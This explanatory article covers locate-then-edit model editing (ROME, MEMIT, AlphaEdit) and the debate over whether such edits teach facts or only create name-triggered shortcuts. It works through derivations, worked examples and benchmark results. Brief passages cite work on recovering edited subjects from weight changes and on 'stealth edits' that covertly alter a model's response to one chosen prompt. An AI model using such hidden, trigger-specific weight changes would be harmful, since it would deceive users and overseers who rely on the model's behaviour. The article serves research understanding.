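# Shortcuts in model editing: whether minimal changes to a language model's weights teach it a fact or only trigger an output

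## How a fact is edited by changing a few weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It holds many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, it will continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Some of these facts are wrong and others go out of date once training stops, but retraining the whole model is expensive. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is a cheaper way to change what a trained model outputs about one chosen fact.

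*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides editing methods into those that attach extra modules to an unchanged model and those that alter a small share of its weights. Researchers disagree most sharply about the second group, especially the locate-then-edit methods, which have dominated the field since 2022. These methods pick a spot in the network and compute a change to the weights there. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the general goal of editing as a sum of two losses. One falls as the model gives the new output on the edited prompt, and the other rises as the model's outputs on unrelated text drift from what they were. This is a minimal-change objective because it aims for one new output with as little else altered as possible. Researchers dispute whether a model that meets this objective has learned the fact or has only acquired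 a tendency to print a certain word after a certain name.

### The parts of a fact

Editing research treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In Liu and colleagues' running example, the subject is the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the relation is "mother tongue" and the object is "French". An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with a new one, called the edit target, which here is "English". A prompt such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" supplies the subject and relation and leaves the model to fill in the object.

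The edit target here is deliberately false. The example comes from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). A model usually gives such statements a low probability before the edit, so a successful edit has to raise that probability substantially. If the model already gave the new answer a fairly high probability, almost any method would appear to work.

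The triple has a direction, so an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. Meng and colleagues note that changing both takes two edits. They did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, which fits the triple form less well.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model on which much of the early editing research ran, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard description of what a layer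 does to the vector h at one position:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

The term a comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term m comes from a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector and passes it on. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

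Attention in these models is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, the last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt. In "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "Danielle Darrieux's favourite dish is", the vectors at the end of the name are identical in every layer, because the prompts differ only after the name. If the relation comes before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the vector at the name can depend on it. Words after the name take effect only at later positions, where attention retrieves information from the name's position and combines it with the rest of the sentence.

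The edit itself happens inside a feed-forward block. The block has two weight matrices. One widens the vector, from 1,600 to 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL, and a simple nonlinear function then acts on each entry. The other matrix, W, brings the result back to 1,600 entries. The vector that enters W at the last token of the subject is the key, k, and the vector that comes out is the value, v, so that v = Wk. (Attention has keys and values of its own, which are a different thing.)

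The names come from a comparison with computer memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each unit inside the block responds to a pattern in the text and contributes a matching set of likely next tokens. Meng and colleagues instead treated the whole matrix W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. In such a memory, a single matrix stores many key-value pairs, and multiplying it by a stored key gives approximately the matching value. In this view, a fact about Darrieux is one such pair, and an edit replaces the value while keeping the key.

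### ROME, step by step

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on this idea, and most later locate-then-edit methods descend from it.

To decide where to edit, they ran an experiment they call causal tracing. They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. This lowered the average probability of the right object from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent. They then kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its value from the undisturbed run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt had a strong effect, as expected, because the model makes its prediction there. They also discovered a second site at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring the layer 15 vector there recovered 8.7 percentage points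 on average. At the same site, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward blocks look up the subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. ROME therefore changes W in one middle layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL) and takes its key at the last token of the subject. This choice is based on averages, and the last token isn't always the most important. For "Windows Media Player", the token that mattered most in recalling the manufacturer was "Windows".

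Once the location is fixed, ROME obtains the key by running the model on text that ends with the subject's name and recording the vector that enters W. Because earlier words affect that vector, ROME places various short random passages before the name and averages the results. The average is meant to represent Darrieux in any sentence, so the key used in the update contains little or nothing about the relation being edited. Without the random passages, ROME's combined score on CounterFact dropped from 89.2 to 86.1.

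The target vector, v*, takes more work. It is the value that would make the model produce the edit target if W returned it at the end of the name. Nobody can write such a vector down by hand, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent, a procedure that improves a guess in small steps. All the weights stay frozen during the search. The only thing that changes is a trial vector z, which replaces the feed-forward output at the last token of the subject. The search looks for the z that minimises this loss:

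L(z) = −(1/N) Σⱼ log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + λ · KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here P is the unedited model's probability and P_z is the probability with z in place. The edit prompt is p, the edit target is o*, and the xⱼ are N random passages placed before p. The logarithm term is small when the model gives "English" a high probability after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" across all N passages.

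The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) uses a different prompt, p′, of the form "Danielle Darrieux is a". It grows if the model's continuations of that prompt move away from what they were before the edit, and λ sets how much it counts. The term is meant to keep the model's general description of the subject the same, so that Darrieux remains an actress when her mother tongue changes. Meng and colleagues call the failure it guards against essence drift, which it does not always prevent. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game in one sample as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

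The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95 per cent for the edit target if the other terms in the loss are negligible. The loss includes nothing about Darrieux's other properties apart from the "is a" prompt, and it does not constrain how the model produces the new answer.

What remains is to change W so that it returns v* when it receives k. Infinitely many matrices do this. ROME selects among them by looking at ordinary text: Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 keys from Wikipedia articles, taking every token and not only names, and computed C, the average of kkᵀ over those keys. C records which directions ordinary keys occupy and how strongly. The new matrix is

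W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states most plainly the problem that this formula solves. If K is the matrix whose columns are the ordinary keys, then among all matrices W′ that satisfy W′k = v* exactly, ROME's minimises ‖W′K − WK‖², the total squared change in the layer's outputs on those keys.

Let Δ = W′ − W. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The condition Δk = v* − Wk then gives Λ = (v* − Wk)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). C can be a sum or an average, because any constant factor cancels.

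The edit is therefore the smallest change in the sense that it alters one layer's output as little as possible, averaged over ordinary text. The weights themselves may change by more than they need to. The formula also doesn't limit how much the model's final answers change, because in GPT-2 XL another 29 layers process that output before the model produces a word. And because an average over Wikipedia gives almost no weight to any one person, a change can count as tiny even if it badly affects everything the model outputs about Darrieux.

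### A worked example

For example, in two dimensions, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let the subject's key be k = (2, 1) and the target vector be v* = (2, 7). Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and ½, so ordinary keys are larger on average in the first coordinate than in the second.

Before the edit, W returns (2, 1) for the subject, so the missing part, v* − Wk, is (0, 6). The inverse of C has diagonal entries 1 and 2, so C⁻¹k is (2, 2) and kᵀC⁻¹k is 2·2 + 1·2 = 6. The update is the column (0, 6) times the row (2, 2), divided by 6, which gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 2). Adding this to W, which is the identity, gives W′ with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3).

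| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited subject | (2, 1) | (2, 7) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 8) |

The edited subject gets exactly its target. For any other key, the size of the change depends on the key's overlap with C⁻¹k, which is (2, 2). The key (1, −1) has an overlap of 1·2 − 1·2 = 0, so the edit doesn't affect it. The key (1, 2) has an overlap of 6, the same as the subject's own, so it receives the full addition of (0, 6), even though the edit wasn't meant to change it. Real keys have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for them not to overlap, but any subject whose key does overlap with C⁻¹k still gets a share of the edit.

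In this example, ROME changes the weights more than necessary so that it disturbs ordinary outputs less. Ignoring C and minimizing only the sum of the squared weight changes would make the second row of the update (2.4, 1.2) instead of (2, 2). That sum would be 7.2, against 8 for ROME, but the average squared disturbance to ordinary outputs would be 6.48, against 6 for ROME. ROME reduces the disturbance by shifting some of the change to the coordinate that ordinary keys use less.

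Every row of the update is a multiple of the single row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, which is what "rank one" means in the method's name. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses this property in an attack. Because the change to the weights contains information about the subject's key, an attacker can score candidate subjects by how closely their keys match it. The relation affects the update only through v*, so it leaves no separate trace in the row.

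### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) developed it into MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. MEMIT replaces the exact condition W′k = v* with a least-squares fit, so a single calculation can insert thousands of facts. It also spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, adds a projection that confines the change to directions that ordinary keys hardly use, so outputs for those keys stay almost fixed even after a long series of edits.

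These methods are closely related. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to a single layer and a single edit, its scores on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (a model with 6 billion parameters) were nearly the same as ROME's. In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the search for the target vector from the calculation of the weights, and treat the calculation as solved. MEMIT and AlphaEdit mainly improve the calculation. Both still find their target vectors by gradient descent on the probability of the edit target, so any flaw in a vector carries over into the weights.

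Editing several facts at once shows how little information a key contains. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) gave MEMIT sets of facts about one person, such as "John Smith's father is Bob". Because the relation comes after the name, every fact in a set has the same key but a different target vector, and no matrix can return different outputs for the same input. The success rate dropped sharply with as few as two facts and fell below 50 per cent with ten. In batches of 100 on GPT-J, it was 27 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when every fact had a different subject.

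Dong and colleagues then computed one shared target vector for all the facts about a subject, which raised the figure to 51 per cent. This partial recovery shows that one vector at the subject's name can serve several relations to some extent, with later layers drawing different answers from it depending on the prompt. The mechanism therefore does not force an edited model to give the same answer to every question about a subject, and whether the model does so depends on what the target vector contains.

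### How researchers score an edit

The usual scores come from CounterFact, which has 21,919 records. One of them moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It contains the prompt used for the edit, two rewordings such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten prompts about other institutions that really are in Ankara, among them the Turkish Red Crescent. Meng and colleagues derive three measures from such records:

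- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the edit target a higher probability than the old object on the edited prompt.
- Paraphrase success is the same share on the reworded prompts. Many papers call it generalization.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the model still prefers their correct object to the edit target.

These are comparisons between two candidate answers, so an edit counts as effective if the model gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara", even when some third word is more likely than either. Other studies use a stricter test on zsRE, a question-answering dataset that editing papers often use alongside CounterFact, and require the new object to be the model's top answer. Two figures for "efficacy" may therefore measure different things.

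The scores should also be compared with those of the unedited model. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already prefers the false object in 22.2 per cent of CounterFact cases, and it prefers the correct object on only 78.1 per cent of the neighbourhood prompts. A specificity of 75 per cent after an edit is therefore a small loss of 3.1 percentage points.

Specificity in this original form measures only whether other subjects keep their own answers for the same relation, which is better called subject specificity. Relation specificity is whether the edited subject keeps its answers for other relations, and *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added a test for it to CounterFact. In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu and colleagues give the example of an edit that makes the footballer Lionel Messi a citizen of Germany. Subject specificity would fall if other players became German as well, and relation specificity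 would fall if the model started giving wrong answers about Messi's family.

The difference matters because of shortcuts, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Their best-known example is an image classifier that appears to recognise cows well but fails when the cow is on a beach. Most cows in its training pictures stood on grass, and the network had learned to rely on the grass. Test pictures from the same source could not reveal this, because the cows in them stood on grass too.

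In model editing, a shortcut is a way of meeting the edit objective that relies on a surface cue, such as the subject's name, rather than on what the sentence says. The Darrieux edit is meant to make the model answer "English" when asked about her mother tongue. A model that answered "English" whenever her name came up would be using a shortcut, but it could still score perfectly on efficacy, paraphrase success and subject specificity.

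## The view that an edit rewrites a stored fact

Researchers who developed locate-then-edit methods had reasons to think their edits did more than make a model output a particular word after a name. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to study where GPT models store facts, and secondarily to change those facts. They reasoned that if the weights in a middle layer hold a subject's properties, changing those weights should change the fact however it is worded and leave other subjects unaffected. An edit in the wrong place should fail one of these two tests.

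### From causal tracing to a claim about storage

In the causal tracing experiment, restoring one middle-layer vector at the end of the subject's name brought back nearly half of the probability that the noise had removed. But that vector could have been carrying information that the model worked out elsewhere. To test the role of the feed-forward blocks, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration with those blocks frozen in their noisy state at the same position. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring vectors in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing the attention blocks did not produce this pattern. The lowest-layer vectors therefore seem to need the middle feed-forward blocks to turn a name into an answer, as they would if those blocks worked like a lookup table.

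Meng and colleagues drew a storage hypothesis from this, in which the properties that the middle blocks supply add up from layer to layer. They also conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact.

The traces looked similar in models of up to 20 billion parameters and under several kinds of noise, but they are less precise than the hypothesis. Restoring the output of a single feed-forward block usually did almost nothing, and the 6.6-point effect came from restoring ten neighbouring blocks together. Tracing also measures vectors in a running model and doesn't show which weights produced them; editing was supposed to show that.

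### The original results for ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL, changing one fact at a time. They compared it with ordinary training on the new statement (fine-tuning) in one layer, with the same training under a cap on how far any weight could move, and with MEND, in which a second network learns to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change. The scores are percentages:

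| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Subject specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Capped fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method could make the model prefer the new answer on the edited prompt, but only ROME also did well on both paraphrase success and specificity. On GPT-J, over 2,000 records, it reached 99.9 per cent efficacy and 99.1 per cent paraphrase success, while specificity fell from 83.0 to 78.9 per cent.

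The developers gave most weight to the paraphrases. Meng and colleagues' MEMIT paper gives the example of an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. If the edit had only overfitted to one prompt, the model should fail on "What sport does he play professionally?" The test can detect such overfitting, since the success rate of capped fine-tuning fell by half when the wording changed. ROME computes its target vector from a single wording, preceded by random passages, yet its edits almost always worked with other wordings.

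Text generated by the edited model also supported this view. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, GPT-2 XL wrote that he often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed it near Loch Lomond, which the edit had not mentioned. Meng and colleagues selected these samples, but they also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts for 50 edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as text from capped fine-tuning when rating which was more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

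The location of the edit also mattered. When Meng and colleagues ran ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL, paraphrase success peaked at the last token of the subject in layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Edits at earlier or later tokens carried over poorly to new wordings, affected other subjects, or both.

MEMIT extended these results to 10,000 CounterFact edits in one model. On GPT-J, it reached 98.9 per cent efficacy, 88.6 per cent paraphrase success and 73.7 per cent specificity, down from 83.5 per cent specificity before editing. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, it scored 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 per cent. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, which is chance level for choosing between the two candidate answers. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, where the new object has to be the model's top answer, MEMIT raised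 GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent. Accuracy on paraphrases reached 89.7 per cent.

These results are strong evidence that the edited model has not just memorised a sentence, but weaker evidence that the edit changed a fact, because the CounterFact paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name. If the edit had only linked that name to the new answer, the model would still give the new answer when the prompt was paraphrased.

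### AlphaEdit's argument for protecting other knowledge

MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones, so it loses some accuracy on both. Fang and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit avoids this trade-off. Let K₀ be the matrix whose columns are the keys of the knowledge to preserve. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, and the layer's outputs for those keys do not change, however large the update is.

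To obtain such an update, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those whose eigenvalue is zero, which are the directions that no preserved key uses. With these as the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ removes everything else, so PK₀ = 0. AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and target vectors, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits.

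The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows what the projection does and doesn't protect. Suppose that all ordinary keys lie on the first axis, so P keeps only the second coordinate. Ignoring the size penalty, the edit that sends (2, 1) to (2, 7) now multiplies the second coordinate by 7. It leaves an ordinary key such as (3, 0) unchanged, but sends the key (1, 2), which lies off that axis, to (1, 14).

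In a real model the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. K₀ is also only a sample of keys from Wikipedia. If two prompts begin with the same subject's name, they share the key that the edit targets, so the projection can't protect one fact about the subject while the edit changes the other.

AlphaEdit still performed much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, it had 98.9 per cent efficacy and 94.2 per cent paraphrase success, against 65.7 and 64.7 for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tasks held steady through 3,000 edits, while those of the competing methods approached zero after 2,000. Subject specificity still fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, so the proof, which covers one layer's outputs on sampled keys, did not extend to the model's answers about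 neighbouring subjects.

### What a reproduction confirmed

Suresh and Hariharan reran the released code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (June 2026). On the three original models, they obtained nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity, but could not reproduce the scores for generated text, and the text itself was incoherent. A different text-generation function appeared to fix the incoherence in the unedited models but not in the edited ones, and they could not tell whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem. The main scores would not reveal such damage because they compare the probabilities of given answers, without having the model write text.

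AlphaEdit had mixed results on newer models. It worked on Qwen2.5 3B, where efficacy reached 99.8 per cent and specificity fell by only 4 points. It also worked on two small Llama 3.2 models, though their specificity fell by more than 20 points. On Gemma 2 2B, efficacy reached only 45.3 per cent, and accuracy on zsRE fell from 10.9 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalisation step that rescales the feed-forward output after the edited matrix. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already gave right and wrong completions nearly equal probabilities.

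They then continued editing past the 3,000 edits of the original study. CounterFact efficacy, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Model | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may fill up at around 5,000 edits. That would explain the drop but not GPT-J's recovery, and they leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation.

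General abilities declined most in Llama 3 8B, the model that started out strongest. Its F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J changed much less. AlphaEdit's protection therefore holds at the scale Fang and colleagues tested, but it depends on the model and doesn't last indefinitely.

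### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to the storage argument. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, then an edit should work best in the layers where tracing has the strongest effect for that fact. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts.

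Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible gain in probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, leaving much still to explain, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL,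 zsRE and paraphrase success.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact held in other layers, because every layer adds to the same running total. This fits the earlier conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. It also weakens the claim that the edit rewrites the stored fact, since a large enough addition in one layer could change the answer while leaving the old fact's weights untouched. They still credit tracing with helping to identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit, even though it doesn't help to choose the layer.

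Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned whether a successful edit shows where a model stores information. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model, not individual facts, and changed the outputs of attention heads, the separate units within an attention block. With a standard intervention, 16 heads chosen for their link to truthfulness worked far better than random ones. Once Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set, random heads often did just as well. When they edited only one head, 5 of the 24 they tried matched training across the whole model. If the same holds for facts, ROME's success at a given layer is weak evidence that the fact was stored there, because ROME also optimises its target vector.

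Later work has not shown that tracing is a reliable general guide to the best layer to edit. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) starts from the premise that existing methods for choosing a layer fail, and proposes using gradients instead. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

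The best reply accepts the criticism of causal tracing but rejects the conclusion that location is irrelevant. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that methods which measure effects on the final output tend to find the parts of the model that extract and format an answer, and to miss the parts that look it up. To find the lookup stage directly for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors and picked the layers where the athlete's sport rapidly became readable. For CounterFact, they picked the feed-forward blocks that contributed most to the later extraction step.

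Guo and colleagues then trained only those blocks on the new answers, in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. These edits held up better under multiple-choice questions than edits guided by causal tracing or edits made by training the whole model. When the researchers retrained the edited models on the original answers to half of the edited facts, the original answers to the other half returned more slowly than after the other edits, or not at all. Edits guided by output tracing often did no better than training the whole model.

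This is good evidence that models have a lookup stage and that it matters for editing. It supports ROME less, because ROME inserts a single optimised vector, whereas Guo and colleagues used gradient training that also included other facts and ordinary text.

### The prompts that are missing

In the three main CounterFact scores, the edit target is a wrong answer only on prompts about other subjects. CounterFact also has the model write freely about the edited subject, but the consistency score compares that text with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the new property. After the Curie edit, medical vocabulary can therefore raise the score even where it is out of place.

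In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues identify this lack of negative cases as the flaw that lets shortcuts be mistaken for knowledge. After the Curie edit, for example, none of the three scores would include a prompt such as "Pierre Curie was born in the city of", where "medicine" is the wrong answer.

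## The view that the objective itself rewards shortcuts

Better tests would expose shortcuts but would not prevent them. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues argue that the editing objective lacks negative cases just as the scores do, and that this makes shortcuts likely. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Deep neural networks contain shortcuts, so their outputs can change for reasons unrelated to what the input means.
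2. Adversarial attacks show that a small change aimed at one output easily finds such a shortcut.
3. A model edit is also a small change aimed at one output, though it alters the weights and an attack alters the input.
4. The editing objective covers when the model should output the edit target and leaves out when it should not.

They conclude that editing tends to tie the target to the name ("English" to "Darrieux"), whatever the rest of the sentence says.

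### What adversarial examples show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. They raised or lowered the image's pixel values by 0.007, too little for a person to notice. GoogLeNet then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence.

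They computed the change η directly:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss of a model with weights θ on image x with correct label y. Its gradient gives the direction to change each number in the image to increase the loss. The formula keeps only that direction and changes each number by ε, here 0.007.

Such small steps can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A single linear unit multiplies its n inputs by weights and adds the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight, the total grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.1, steps of 0.007 add up to 70. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like this unit.

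Liu and colleagues point out that the classifier can be made to output "gibbon" either by replacing the panda in the picture with a gibbon or by adding noise that means nothing to a person. They suspect that editing methods do the equivalent of adding noise. The analogy is imperfect because the formula in the panda example only pushes the classifier away from the correct label, and "gibbon" happened to be the result. An edit has a chosen target, as some adversarial attacks do.

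### How strong the conclusion is

Liu and colleagues call their idea a hypothesis and say that their experiments make shortcuts likely. In the experiments, edited models often still answer "English" after "is not", and they are worse at judging whether the new statement is true than at completing it. In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that "precise edit and semantic completeness are conflicting goals", and they describe the tension as intrinsic to this kind of editing. By semantic completeness they mean that the edit responds to the whole sentence, including small words such as "not".

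The fourth premise is too strong. Liu and colleagues simplify their analysis by leaving out the part of the objective that preserves other knowledge. That part contains cases where the edit target would be wrong, though the sampled Wikipedia text will rarely mention Darrieux. ROME's search for the target vector also includes one negative case about her, the prompt "Danielle Darrieux is a".

A rough calculation shows that this one prompt matters. Suppose the unedited model gives "English" a probability of 0.0001 after "Danielle Darrieux is a", and a crude link from her name to the word raises it to 0.99. The KL term is then about 9. Even with a weight λ of 0.01, it would add 0.09 to the loss, more than the 0.05 at which the search stops. The objective therefore penalises a model that outputs "English" after every mention of her name, but not one that does so whenever a sentence should be completed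 with one of her attributes, such as her employer or her favourite dish. The premise holds for this narrower kind of shortcut.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

Locate-then-edit methods are minimal in three respects. They specify one new output, intervene at one site (the last token of the subject, in one layer or a few), and make the smallest weight change that produces the output. Liu and colleagues treat all three as a single drive for precision, but only the first leaves the edit underdetermined, meaning that many different edits would produce the required output.

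Once the key and the target vector are fixed, ROME's formula for the smallest weight change has exactly one solution. A shortcut can arise at this step only if the key or the target vector already allows it.

The target vector in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries, but the search only has to bring a single number, the loss, down to 0.05. The loss changes smoothly with the vector, so if one vector brings it below that level, every vector close enough to it does too. Quite different vectors may also succeed. All of these vectors make the model produce "English" on the edited prompt, but almost all their other effects on the model can differ.

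The two-dimensional example from the first section makes this concrete. There the subject's key was (2, 1), the unedited matrix returned (2, 1), and the target vector was (2, 7). Now add two invented rules for the later layers:

- On the mother-tongue prompt, they produce "English" if the two entries of the value add up to at least 9.
- On a prompt about her favourite dish, they produce "English" if the second entry is at least 5.

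The targets (2, 7) and (8, 1) satisfy the demand equally well, but (2, 7) also makes the model give "English" as her favourite dish, while (8, 1) doesn't change its answer about the dish. ROME's formula can't distinguish between them because both lie at a distance of 6 from the old value and both updates disturb ordinary outputs by an average of 6. The loss contains no term for the dish, so which target the search reaches depends on where it starts and how the loss slopes.

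Later work has not closed this gap. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) still describes the standard procedure as maximising the probability of a single target output and then changing the weights as little as possible. The gap also allows edits that are far too narrow. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small weight change can alter a model's response to one chosen prompt and leave its other behaviour almost unchanged.

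The remaining kind of minimality, the single site, limits what the edited weights can respond to. That limit follows from the architecture.

### A derivation: words after the name cannot change the key

*Relation Also Knows* states in words that an edit at the last subject token cannot take account of relation words that come later. The proof uses only the structure of a transformer with causal attention. The tokens of a prompt are numbered from 1, and the subject's name ends at position i.

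- Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and its position number.
- Suppose that, after some layer, the vector at every position j depends only on tokens 1 to j. In the next layer, attention at position i combines vectors from positions 1 to i, and the feed-forward block works on position i alone. The new vector at position i therefore depends only on tokens 1 to i.
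- By induction, this is true in every layer. The network computes the key k from these vectors, so k also depends only on tokens 1 to i.
- A matrix gives one output for one input. Two prompts with the same key therefore get the same value, from the original matrix W and from the edited matrix W′ alike.

The prompts "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" are identical through the end of her name, so the edited matrix takes in the same vector for both and produces the same output. In the numerical example, the input is (2, 1) and the output is (2, 7) for both prompts.

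The two prompts start to differ at the position of "not". The edited matrix also operates there, but the edit did not target the key at that position, so any effect there is incidental. To treat the new value differently when the sentence contains "not", the model must rely on the layers above the edit, which combine information from the two positions and which ROME does not change.

An edit at the end of the name therefore can't store a rule such as "English, unless the sentence contains 'not'". This doesn't settle the argument in favour of Liu and colleagues, because facts that the model learned in ordinary training are under the same restriction. In the unedited model, the vectors at "Darrieux" are identical for "is" and "is not", so later layers have to account for the negation. The dispute is then about whether those layers can handle a value found by gradient descent as well as they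 handle the values that came from training.

### When the relation comes before the name

When the relation comes before the subject, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The favourite dish of Danielle Darrieux is" may produce different keys. An edit could in principle use this difference to apply to only one of the sentences.

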